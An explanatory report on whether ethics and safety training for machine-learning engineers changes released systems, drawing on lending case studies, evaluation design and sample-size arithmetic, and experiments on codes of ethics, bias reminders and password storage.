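# Does ethics and safety training change what machine-learning engineers ship?

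## Who decides what a machine-learning system ships with, and where training comes in

In machine learning, engineers build software by fitting a model to past examples instead of writing each rule by hand. Lenders use such models to score applicants, employers to sort job applications, and online platforms to choose what people see. The models can fail some groups more often than others, expose private data or cause accidents. The industry calls its work on these problems responsible AI, and a good part of that work is teaching. Universities offer courses in AI ethics, companies run workshops for staff, professional bodies publish codes of conduct, and some regulators require firms to train their employees. This teaching is aimed at practitioners, meaning the engineers, data scientists, designers and product managers whose work shapes an AI system. The hope is that people who know more will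 ship better systems. Shipping a system means putting it into use by staff, customers or the public.

How reasonable that hope is depends on how much of a released system its engineers decide. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Awareness of responsible AI had grown over those years, but more than 120 of the studies reported that practitioners had too little expertise or training for the work, and more than 120 reported that companies gave it lower priority than other AI development. A course can help with missing expertise, but it can do much less about a company's priorities.

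### A loan model from idea to monitoring

*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of an AI system, such as a model that scores loan applicants, into nine stages: value proposition, problem formulation, data collection, data processing, statistical modelling, testing, validation, deployment and monitoring.

Two lenders, the Dutch bank ING and the American student-loan company Earnest, show who decides what along the way. Haakman, Cruz and colleagues interviewed 17 ING staff for *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised* (2020). Earnest settled with Massachusetts for $2.5 million in July 2025 (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The details of the Earnest case come from the settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. They are the state's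 allegations, and Earnest denies them.

At ING, a project begins when a business department brings a problem, or when a technical team spots data or a method that might make money. The two sides define the problem together and ask whether machine learning suits it. The product owner, the manager responsible for what the product should do, then sets the project's requirements with the business side. The bank adds its own requirements, such as that staff be able to explain the models, which rules out most black-box methods. An engineer with some ethics and safety training could argue at this point for a simpler system, or for none.

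Next the team has to turn the business aim into something it can measure. Databases don't record creditworthiness directly, for example, so the team might predict the probability that a borrower will miss a payment, the example in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023). The choice of target can make a model unfair before anyone has trained it. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives three reasons: the target may be unevenly spread across groups, the records may measure it less accurately for some groups, or the available data may predict it less well for some. Inaccurate records are especially hard to catch because the test data usually contain the same errors as the training data, so the model's test results look fine.

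Passi and Barocas also watched a team choose a target. Their six months of fieldwork included a project at a firm that sold car dealers the contact details of people with poor credit. The project manager wanted "better" leads, which came to mean people a particular dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team used credit scores instead. The business analysts' rule of thumb was that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the team defined a good lead as a person who scored above that. Data scientists and business staff both contributed to that decision, and fairness rarely came up explicitly. The firm halted the project because the model was too inaccurate, so this target never shipped. An engineer who knew the three reasons could have asked, each time the team substituted one measure for another, which people would no longer count as "good".

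At ING, a data owner controls each dataset, staff must formally request anything sensitive, and some members of a project may never see the data. Within those limits, the people who build the model choose its inputs. Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the "cohort default rate", the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. The rate doesn't include race, but according to the state, Black and Hispanic applicants lost points because of it more often than white applicants did. A trained engineer could have scored past applicants with and without the variable and compared the results by group. But American credit rules restrict what a lender may record about an applicant's race or sex, so the engineer would probably need to estimate group membership and get a lawyer's consent to do so.

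Data scientists have the most freedom in modelling. At ING they start with a simple baseline, compare more complex models with it and choose the measures of success, though they can use only software packages that the bank has approved. At this stage a trained engineer can, without asking anyone, report error rates separately for each group and, among models of nearly equal accuracy, prefer the one with the smallest gap between groups.

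Testing checks whether the system works as its builders intended, and validation checks whether it meets the conditions for release, including legal and ethical ones. Haakman and colleagues found that ING had automated checks for correctness but none for fairness, security or interpretability. Each model there has an owner who answers for its risks, and a separate risk team reviews it, largely by reading documents that the developers wrote. The reviewers therefore depend heavily on what the engineers chose to write down, including whether they recorded gaps they already knew about. One IT manager complained that people spend 70% of their time writing Word files to show that their code complies. American banks work under new guidance on such reviews, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The law firm Orrick, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance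 for Banks* (2026), reads it as putting less weight on the reviewers' independence and more on the rigour of the review.

Lawyers decide how large a gap between groups the company can defend, and their answer can change even if the model doesn't. Such gaps can amount to disparate impact, the legal term for a rule that looks neutral but falls harder on one group. In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) declared that the federal law against credit discrimination does not cover disparate impact (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on 21 July (National Consumer Law Center, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). Opponents are suing in Washington and, since 29 October, in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict rules of their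 own (American Banker, *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*). The legal department may therefore tell an engineer to fix a gap in one state but accept the same gap in another.

The model's owner or a more senior manager usually decides whether to release it. Some teams at ING put their own models into service, and others hand them to engineers who rewrite them for the bank's live systems. Company rules and staff decisions can also affect applicants. At the lender Earnest, written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any departure from the model's recommendation, but until 2018 individual underwriters overrode the model at their own discretion. Until June 2023 the company also rejected every applicant without at least a green card, before assessing their ability to repay. Removing every bias from the scoring model would not have helped those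 applicants. Someone with ethics and safety training might have asked to test the whole process from application to decision.

Data-science teams at ING mostly monitor their own models after release, using dashboards they built. A trained engineer would add each group's approval rates and errors to the dashboard. Earnest must now test its models for fairness every year and after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also let anyone in the company report bias without repercussions.

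Engineers, then, have the most say in the middle of the process and the least at its start and end. The tools available to help are concentrated in the middle too. Kuehnert and colleagues sorted 226 responsible-AI tools by user and stage, and found that most serve designers and developers who are collecting data, processing it, modelling or testing. Few serve leaders, and few address the choice of problem or the deployment. A lender could therefore give its data scientists all of these tools and still reject applicants under a rule that no data scientist wrote. Only 36.3% of the tools came with any sign that their makers had checked whether they were usable or effective.

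### The kinds of intervention

An intervention is anything that someone introduces to change what practitioners do. Seven kinds matter most for engineers:

- A code of ethics is a written statement of duties, from a professional body or a company. It may tell engineers to avoid discrimination, and leaves them to work out what that means for a college's default rate.
- A university course reaches students, often years before they meet a loan model.
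- A workplace course reaches staff, and can be anything from an hour online to long mentoring by a colleague.
- A certificate records that a person has passed an examination or finished a course.
- A checklist sets out questions or steps for a team to go through at a given point in the work.
- A documentation form asks for standard facts. A datasheet describes a dataset and a model card describes a model, with their origins, intended uses and limits.
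- A fairness toolkit is a software library that measures, and sometimes reduces, differences in how a model treats groups of people. Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 are well-known examples.

Courses and certificates teach people, usually away from their work. People use checklists, forms and toolkits during the work itself, although they need some training to use them well. The Earnest settlement includes both kinds of measure. Massachusetts required training in anti-discrimination law for the underwriters who judge applications by hand, and annual tests, an inventory and an oversight team for the models.

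### From noticing to acting

For training to change a release, an engineer must notice a problem, understand it, know a remedy, want to apply it, and have the time and authority to do so. Deng and colleagues similarly distinguish awareness of an issue, knowledge of how to deal with it, and attitudes, meaning how much people value the issue against speed or accuracy. In *Behavior Matters*, Dong, Patil and colleagues (2024) borrow a model from psychology in which behaviour depends on capability, opportunity and motivation. Clinicians have used theories of this kind to help smokers quit, and Dong and colleagues propose using them on data scientists, though without a trial to show that it works. They also discuss the Fogg model, which adds a trigger that prompts the act at the right moment. A checklist can supply that trigger, but a course the engineer took last year probably can't.

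The loan model can go wrong at every step. Its builders may never notice the problem. Massachusetts alleges that Earnest did not test its models for disparate impact at all. The company had a procedure that should have led someone to ask about this. Its policy called for a certification that any new underwriting criterion complied with the company's fair-lending rules, but the compliance officer never received one in writing.

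Even if a test shows that the model turns down women more often than equally reliable men, the engineer may misunderstand the result. In one study that Deng and colleagues review, participants tried to remove bias by deleting or ignoring the column for sex, although other columns can reveal much the same information. In another, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what the measures meant, then used some of them to argue that the model was fair.

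An engineer who understands the gap still has to choose a remedy, such as dropping an input, retraining the model under a constraint, moving the approval threshold, or finding a better target. In several interview studies in the same review, practitioners did not understand the difference between methods applied during training and methods that adjust the finished model's output.

Each remedy also has a drawback, so the engineer needs motivation to apply it. Removing a predictive variable may lead the lender to approve more loans that go bad, and an engineer judged on accuracy has a reason to keep the variable. The engineer also needs time and authority. A remedy may require the credit officer to give up the variable, the product manager to accept a delay, and the lawyer to allow the test, and any of them can refuse.

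Some arithmetic shows why the weakest link matters so much. Let *p*₁ to *p*₅ be the chances that each step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. The chance that the problem gets fixed is then

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

As an invented example, if the first four steps are each 0.8 and time and authority is 0.1, the product is about 0.04. A perfect course that raised noticing, understanding and knowing a remedy to 1 would increase the product to 0.08. Raising time and authority to 0.8 without a course would increase it to about 0.33. If engineers had ample authority but little knowledge, the course would help more than extra time and authority, so its value depends on the company that sends people to it. A knowledge test at the end of the course would make it look very successful in either company.

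### Ethics training and safety training

Ethics training teaches people to weigh fairness, privacy and public welfare. Safety training teaches them to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. One ethical question about the loan model is whether it should mark down an applicant because other graduates of the same college defaulted. Safety questions include what happens if a data feed breaks overnight and the model approves everybody, and whether fraudsters could learn which answers raise the score. Loss of control hardly arises with a model that only produces a number, but it becomes a serious concern with AI agents that write code or spend money on their own.

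Most studies of AI practitioners concern ethics. Deng and colleagues' review included "safety" and "red teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) among its search terms, but the most studied tasks were fairness testing, explainability and documentation. Surveys in the review differ on practitioners' own priorities. Two found that practitioners rank fairness and transparency below reliability and safety, while two others found fairness and transparency near the top.

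Findings about fairness probably apply to safety at some steps between training and release but not at others. An engineer who has no power to delay a release cannot delay it for either reason. But safety problems can be harder to notice. A lender can measure a gap in approvals using last year's applications, whereas a rare accident may not appear in any data the engineer has.

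## How to tell whether training changed what was shipped

To tell whether a course changed the software that engineers release, an evaluator has to choose an outcome to measure in that software and a comparison that separates the effect of the course from everything else that happened in the company that year. Companies usually learn how many engineers finished the course and how they rated it, but neither figure measures what those engineers released afterwards.

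### Five outcomes, from weakest to strongest

Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to measure and the least informative. People fill in a form at the end of the course, often with the trainer still in the room, and an entertaining speaker scores well. For a software tool, the nearest equivalent is usability, but a tool can make work easier and leave people worse informed. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners, some of whom had tools meant to explain a model's predictions. Those with the tools spent a fifth as long on the task as those without them but were 17% less accurate about the data and the model, so measuring only time would have made the tools look successful.

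Knowledge tests are better evidence, and they are most useful when people fail them, because an engineer who can't read a fairness report won't act on it correctly, while one who can may still do nothing. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) describes an evaluation in which almost half of the participants could not correctly interpret what a model did using the tool alone. It also cites a warning from education research that exam results can end up measuring skill at exams.

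Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *It wasn't me*, measured stated intentions. They randomly gave 263 programmers in the United States one of two short texts. One reported that leading experts hold programmers partly responsible for reducing bias in AI. The other reported that experts leave this to specialised teams, governments and managers. In the same five-minute survey, the programmers then rated statements such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups". Average agreement was 5.36 out of 7 after the encouraging text and 4.72 after the discouraging one. However, the study did not test whether programmers took corrective action, and the quoted statement repeats several words of the encouraging text. There was also no group that read neither text, so the encouraging text may have raised intentions or the discouraging one may have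 lowered them.

The choice of text also affected only some programmers' scores. Those who strongly favoured equality between social groups scored about the same after either text (5.70 and 5.61), while the others scored 5.02 after the encouraging text and 3.71 after the discouraging one. A voluntary ethics course probably attracts mostly people who already care, and they will report good intentions afterwards even if it taught them nothing.

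Some time after the course, an evaluator can ask people what they have done. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), practitioners who had read memorable stories about harm from AI later described changes in how they collected data and checked its quality. One said their team had updated its terms and conditions, which an evaluator could check by asking to see the new terms. Without such checks, people tend to overstate what they changed because they know what the researcher hopes to hear.

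Observing the work avoids that problem but creates others. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked engineers to think aloud while examining unfamiliar training data. Those who had a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often than those without. But they were working in front of a researcher, with no manager waiting for a release. Researchers can also judge what people produce. In one experiment in *Beyond SHAP and Anchors* (2025), 124 participants wrote explanations for the users of a medical AI tool, under different versions of a policy on what such explanations should do. The policy's purpose and level of detail made little difference to what they wrote.

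Companies often count paperwork instead of checking what shipped, which takes less work. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which documentation counts towards practitioners' performance targets, and others in which practitioners treat it as a compliance task. When a company rewards people for completing forms, some will fill them in without thinking.

The shipped outcome is what matters to the people a system affects. For a lender, it might be the difference in wrongful rejections between men and women under the model now in use. Bo Cowgill and colleagues came close to measuring this kind of outcome in an experiment covered in the next section, because they scored the predictions of algorithms that engineers had built for the study.

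Even measures of what was shipped can mislead. If a company counts releases that go out with a known fault, the count can rise after training although the software is no worse, because trained engineers may look harder and find more faults. Independent testers can avoid this problem by checking every release against the same list of faults, without being told which teams took the course. The company should also count abandoned projects, because a figure based only on releases would miss cases where the course persuaded a team to drop a harmful system.

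### Separating the course from everything else

Imagine a lender that trained its data scientists in the spring of 2026 and wants to know in the autumn whether the course worked.

A study could interview engineers who took the training. An engineer might explain that she found a gap between groups and that her manager overruled her, which no database of releases would show. Interviews can show why something happened and what got in the way, but they can't establish how the releases would have looked without the training, because the engineers don't know that.

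A before-and-after comparison sets this autumn's releases against last autumn's. Any difference could come from the course or from something else that changed in between, such as the new federal rule on disparate impact that took effect in July. One of the studies that Deng and colleagues review has the same problem. A researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they felt that people now took AI ethics more seriously, but new laws and press coverage could explain that as well as any training could. Companies also tend to order training after an embarrassing failure. An unusually bad year is usually followed by a more ordinary one, so the figures would probably have improved without the training.

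A natural experiment uses a change that nobody made for research. Suppose one state starts to require a course and its neighbour doesn't. The share of releases with a known fault falls from 30% to 22% in the first state and from 30% to 27% in the second. The neighbour's 3-point fall estimates what would have happened without the course, so the estimated effect of the course is the remaining 5 points. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the share would have changed by the same amount in both states without the course, which the evaluator can partly check by comparing their trends in earlier years. An evaluator can also compare people who just passed a certification exam with people who just failed. The two groups are probably very similar, so a difference in their later work suggests that the certificate itself had an effect.

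In a controlled experiment, the company randomly chooses who takes the course. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including how much they care about ethics and safety. The company should assign whole teams rather than individuals, because trained engineers talk to their teammates and several people usually share responsibility for a release.

A randomized study can still be unrealistic. Berman and colleagues distinguish efficacy, whether a tool can work under ideal conditions, from effectiveness, whether it makes a difference when people use it in their jobs. They describe one evaluation that told participants to act as the decision-maker for their team, so no manager could reject their decisions. A laboratory experiment like this can show that engineers are able to use what they learned, but a company needs an experiment on its own releases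 to find out whether they use it in their work.

### What researchers have measured so far

Researchers have rarely used the stronger designs. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 peer-reviewed papers that collected data from AI practitioners in industry. To find them, they started from 45 papers they already knew, searched four computer-science databases and several others, and followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers. Interviews were used in 106 papers, with an average of 27 participants, surveys in 28, and workshops in 26, with some papers using more than one method. Only two used controlled experiments.

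The review doesn't name the two, but its reference list contains three likely candidates: the survey experiment by Román Almánzar and colleagues, the interpretability experiment by Kaur and colleagues, and the published version of Boyd's datasheet study. None of the three measured a released system.

The review probably makes experiments look a little scarcer than they are, because it left out studies whose only participants were students, academic researchers or crowdworkers. Experimenters can recruit these people most easily. But the missing experiments would be even weaker evidence about what companies release.

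Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published papers that met the review's criteria. Hanna Wallach, one of the five, co-wrote the report that introduced Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit. She and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, also of Microsoft, co-wrote the paper that proposed datasheets. These connections are a reason for some caution about the review's account of how widely companies have adopted toolkits and documentation. They are less of a concern for its finding that companies give this work too little support, because that finding reflects poorly on employers like Microsoft.

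The search ended in August 2025, a year before the review appeared, and most of the studies concern older predictive models. The review therefore covers little research on generative AI, and it lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that researchers still need to study. Only nine of the papers included participants from Asia. The review gives conflicting figures for the share of papers with American participants, about 80% in one passage and 38% in another.

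Berman and colleagues examined how the makers of responsible-AI tools and other researchers had evaluated those tools. They searched in late 2022, found 243 tools, and chose 27, with 37 associated publications, to cover as many types as possible. The sample therefore can't give reliable percentages for the whole field. Most of the evaluations tested usability. Only four publications discussed effectiveness directly. Two of them studied it, both for workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. Three publications relied on the developers' own experience of their tool. Their tally of methods includes workshops, interviews, surveys and worked examples, but no randomised comparison.

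Recruitment was another weakness, because evaluators often found participants through their own contacts, inside their own company or among computer-science students. Berman and colleagues warn that people recruited through contacts may be far more engaged with responsible AI than the intended users, which would make a tool look more effective than it is. Berman and colleagues themselves work in industry research and have built such tools.

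### How many releases a trial needs

Field experiments are also scarce because a trial on real releases has to be large. Suppose a company ships 30% of its releases with a known fault and hopes training will cut this to 20%. It randomly assigns teams to two groups and trains one of them.

The company has to decide how often it can accept a wrong answer. Testing at 5% significance means that if the course does nothing, the trial will still report a difference 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if the course really does cut the rate from 30% to 20%, the trial will detect it 80% of the time. On the normal curve these choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two rates, the number of releases needed in each arm is

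*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290.

The expression in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving the effect that the company wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of releases needed. Rare faults require even more releases. Detecting a fall from 3% to 2% takes about 3,800 per arm, which is one reason it is so hard to tell from accident counts whether safety training prevents rare accidents.

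The formula treats every release as independent, but releases from one team share people, code and a manager, so the tenth adds less information than a release from a new team would. The within-team correlation, written ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if two releases from the same team are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if all of a team's releases turn out the same way. With *m* releases per team, the company must multiply its sample by the design effect:

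1 + (*m* − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45,

for 10 releases per team and a correlation of 0.05. That brings 290 releases to about 421, or 43 teams per arm and 86 in all. The 0.05 is only an assumption, and the company should estimate the real figure from its past releases. At 0.2 it would need 82 teams per arm.

Few companies have that many teams, and waiting for more releases from each one helps only up to a point. With a correlation of 0.05, this design needs at least 15 teams per arm however many releases each team makes, because extra releases don't average out the differences between teams.

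A company with 20 teams could use a staggered rollout instead. Everyone eventually takes the course, but a lottery decides when:

| Teams | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (5 teams) | Untrained | Trained | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Group B (5 teams) | Untrained | Untrained | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Group C (5 teams) | Untrained | Untrained | Untrained | Trained | Trained |
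| Group D (5 teams) | Untrained | Untrained | Untrained | Untrained | Trained |

The analysis compares each team with its own earlier releases, which removes the effect of lasting differences between teams. It also compares trained with untrained teams in the same quarter, so that the effect of a new law or a company-wide deadline isn't mistaken for an effect of the course. Each of the 20 teams would need about 17 releases a quarter to reach 80% power, according to the standard formula for this design with the same rates and correlation as before. With five releases a quarter, the chance of detecting the improvement would be below 40%. The calculation also assumes that the course works at once and doesn't wear off.

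A company too small for this can still test an earlier step. Berman and colleagues recommend writing down in advance how a tool should achieve its aim, as a chain of if-then statements, and ideally evaluating each link. For a fairness course, one link might be that engineers report error rates for each group. If the course raised the share of releases with such a report from 20% to 60%, a trial could detect the change with about 20 releases per arm, before the adjustment for teams. That rise wouldn't prove that the released systems had improved. But if the share barely moved, the course is very unlikely to have improved them in the way its designers intended.

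## Codes of ethics, reminders and instructions tested on engineers

The simplest way to influence engineers is with a short message, such as a code of ethics, a reminder that their data may be biased, or an explicit request for a secure product. Researchers can test such messages cheaply in controlled experiments. These experiments can't show what a long course would do, but courses contain many such messages, and the results give some idea of which ones people act on.

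### Showing engineers a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has a code of ethics for people who work in computing. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading the code changes what software developers say they would do. They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience.

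Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the backbone was the ACM code, saw a short version of it, and could open the full text in another tab. Everyone then worked through 11 scenarios, choosing one of two actions or answering that they were unsure. Most of the scenarios came from questions programmers had posted online, about topics such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. In one scenario, participants decided whether to copy work data onto a personal hard drive to continue at home. Another resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the carmaker's software detected official tests and reduced pollution only during them.

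The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or for professionals. In the Volkswagen scenario, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code said they would write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it. McNamara and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the two students who had neither opened the code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the page that introduced the company, and the result did not change.

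However, the study was small. With about 50 professionals in each group, the sample-size formula in the previous section gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points. For the students, the figure is about 33 points. The researchers also corrected for testing 11 scenarios at once, which made differences even harder to detect. The largest difference among the professionals was 21 points, in a scenario about intellectual property where 71% of those with the code and 50% of those without it chose the same action. Among students, the figures for that action were 45% and 47%, so the professionals' difference may well be due to chance. If the code had changed one decision in ten, which would be a worthwhile effect for a few minutes' reading, the study would probably not have detected it.

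The control group had read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested only what the ACM code adds to a general statement of that kind. It measured intentions, and it provides little evidence about codes that companies enforce. McNamara and colleagues also summarise experiments in other fields, several of which found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

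After the scenarios in the same study, the researchers asked participants whether they had recognised any news stories, and 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of the 19 had said they would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students (*p* = .013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might make better decisions if they could see how their choices resemble notorious cases.

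That may be true, but this result can't establish it, because the study didn't randomly assign students to learn about the Volkswagen scandal. Students who follow such news may care more about pollution or corporate fraud, and might have refused anyway. Those who recognised the case also knew how it had ended, so they could tell which answer looked bad, whatever they would do at work. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the same comparison can't be made among professionals. A proper test would give the story to a random half of the participants and then ask everyone about a different kind of cheating.

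### Reminding engineers about biased data

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that comes closest to answering whether ethics training changes what engineers ship. The researchers had about 400 machine-learning engineers each build a model and measured how biased the models were, rather than asking the engineers what they would do.

About 80% of the engineers in *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019) were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was a graded homework assignment. They averaged 1.2 years of work experience, though 31% had already worked as software engineers at a household-name company. The experiment also included 60 freelancers, who averaged almost four years' experience. The preregistered plan was to hire 200 freelancers, so the results reflect people starting their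 careers more than the researchers intended.

Each engineer had to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from biographical details like those in a job application. The data came from an international OECD survey of adult skills. The engineers trained their models on one part of the data and then predicted the scores of 20,000 other people, whose real scores the researchers knew. The researchers also entered some candidates twice, changing only their gender, to see whether the prediction changed. The researchers evaluated 8.2 million predictions.

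A computer assigned the engineers to four groups:

- The control group received training data with a realistic flaw: the sample was unrepresentative in a way that put women at a disadvantage.
- Another group received representative data.
- A reminder group received the flawed data and a short, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- A guidance group received the flawed data, the same reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

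The researchers also varied the rewards within each group. Students faced one of two pass marks and could earn one of two amounts of extra credit, while freelancers competed for prizes. The rewards depended on accuracy on the 20,000 new people, who were a representative sample, so an engineer who corrected the flaw could expect a better grade or a larger prize. Engineers in companies often face the opposite incentive, like the lender's engineer who loses accuracy by dropping a predictive variable. The experiment was therefore a favourable setting for the reminder and the guidance.

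Cowgill and colleagues conclude that biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers with representative data also spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to the rewards, and this extra effort accounted for a third of the benefit of better data. However, the researchers chose how flawed the control group's data would be, and a milder flaw would probably have mattered less.

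The reminder made the models more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance rather than bias. Bias here means that predictions are wrong in the same direction on average, for instance too low for women. Variance means that they scatter. As an invented example, suppose a woman's true score is 250 and many engineers predict it. If their predictions average 240, with a standard deviation of 20, the mean squared error is

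bias² + variance = 10² + 20² = 500.

If a reminder makes the engineers more careful and the standard deviation falls to 15, the error falls by about a third, to 10² + 15² = 325. A company that tracked only accuracy would call the reminder a success, but the predictions for this woman would still be 10 points too low on average.

Engineers who understood the guidance reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their models were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Those who understood the paper were probably better engineers to begin with, so their success doesn't prove that everyone would have succeeded with a clearer paper. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had written in their registration that programmers might not understand the new techniques, or might ignore or misapply them.

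The experiment is also relevant to courses that try to change engineers' attitudes. The researchers gave the engineers an implicit bias test that measures how readily people associate men with careers. They found no evidence that engineers who showed little bias on it wrote less discriminatory code, or that women or members of minorities did. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, too few to say much about those groups. In the survey by Román Almánzar and colleagues, programmers who were more supportive of equality had stronger intentions to act, but the two studies measured different attitudes.

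The published summary doesn't give the size of any of these effects and refers readers to a longer manuscript. Cowgill's CV (2026) still lists the experiment as a 2020 conference paper. The models in the experiment were homework and contest entries that no employer used.

### What the guidance asked engineers to do

The guidance paper drew on methods that give some training examples more weight than others or create additional examples of an under-represented group. The arithmetic of weighting is short. Suppose half of a country's adults live in the north and half in the south, but northerners make up 80% of the training data. Northerners average 270 on the mathematics test and southerners 230. The true national average is 250, but the average in the data is

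0.8 × 270 + 0.2 × 230 = 262.

To correct this, the engineer divides each region's share of the population by its share of the data. Each northerner gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each southerner a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted average is

(0.8 × 0.625 × 270) + (0.2 × 2.5 × 230) = 135 + 115 = 250.

When the engineer trains a model with these weights, a mistake about a southerner counts four times as much as an equally large mistake about a northerner.

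An engineer can easily divide the other way round, which gives weights of 1.6 and 0.4 and an average of about 268, further from the truth than no correction at all. Correct weights reduce bias but increase variance, because the result now depends heavily on a small number of southerners. With the correct weights, 1,000 people give an estimate of the national average about as precise as 640 people drawn equally from the two regions.

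Weighting also assumes that the southerners in the data resemble those who are missing. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua describe training data that fitted stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. If that meant high-scoring women were missing, giving more weight to the remaining women would not have made up for their absence. The engineers had to identify the kind of flaw in their data before they could choose a remedy, and a short paper may not have been enough to teach them that. A course in which engineers corrected a flawed dataset and then saw the true answer might work better, but this experiment did not test one.

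Messages about bias can also lead people to reject a system that would have helped. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, showed business decision-makers randomly chosen arguments about AI and fairness. Managers who read that algorithmic bias is inescapable tended to abandon AI in favour of human review, even when the AI reduced gender and racial gaps. Arguments that compared the AI with current practice had the opposite effect. A course for managers should therefore probably teach them to assess the fairness of the existing process as well as the model.

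### Asking explicitly for security

A reminder leaves the engineer to decide what to do about the problem, whereas a client or manager can ask for a particular result. Alena Naiakshina and colleagues at the University of Bonn tested such requests in a series of experiments on how programmers store passwords. The participants were not machine-learning engineers. Password storage is also simpler than fairness because experts largely agree on how to do it well, which let the researchers score each program.

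A website that keeps passwords in readable form exposes every user if someone steals the database. Developers should store the output of a hash function, which turns a password into a string that is very hard to reverse. At the next login, the site hashes what the user types and checks whether the strings match. Developers should also add a salt, a random value that differs for each user, so that thieves can't look up the hashes of common passwords in a ready-made table. Good password-hashing functions, such as bcrypt, are deliberately slow, which slows down guessing.

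Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues studied 20 computer-science students in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) and expanded the sample to 40 in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018). The students had up to eight hours to write the registration system for a university social network. The researchers asked half of them to store the passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about how easy programming tools were to use. Of the 20 students asked to store passwords securely, 14 tried and 12 managed it to some degree. Two of the other 20 tried, and neither succeeded.

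Fifteen of the 28 students who failed said they would have done it for a real employer. To check that excuse, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up that had lost its developer, and hired 43 freelancers on ordinary contracts. They excluded one who suspected a study, and divided the others' first submissions as follows:

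| First submission | Asked for secure storage (21 freelancers) | Not asked (21 freelancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | 8 | 17 |
| Hashed, but below industry standard | 8 | 2 |
| Hashed to industry standard | 5 | 2 |

The request raised the number who used any hashing from 4 to 13, a statistically significant difference (*p* = .01, or .03 after correction for multiple tests). So the students' excuse was largely wrong, since most freelancers working for what they took to be a real company also left security out unless asked for it. But the request had much less effect on quality. Only 5 of the 21 who were asked reached industry standard, compared with 2 of the 21 who weren't, a difference that could easily be chance. Five of those below that standard used an outdated hash function, MD5, without a salt. Across the study, eight freelancers used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse in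 a moment, and one of them believed it was "very tough to decrypt".

Part of the effect may come from which freelancers took the job. The researchers assigned freelancers to a version of the job before offering it to them. They report that 25 of 51 accepted when the description mentioned security and 23 of 32 when it didn't. Freelancers who knew little about security may have turned down the version that asked for it. The student experiment doesn't have this problem, because the students had already signed up for a study. Its effect was just as large.

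Doubling the pay from €100 to €200 had no significant effect on security. However, 11 of 22 freelancers used hashing at the higher rate, compared with 6 of 20 at the lower one, so a larger study might find an effect. A second request helped: when 18 freelancers submitted code that stored passwords in readable form, the researchers asked them to store the passwords securely, and 12 then used hashing. The additions took a median of about three hours.

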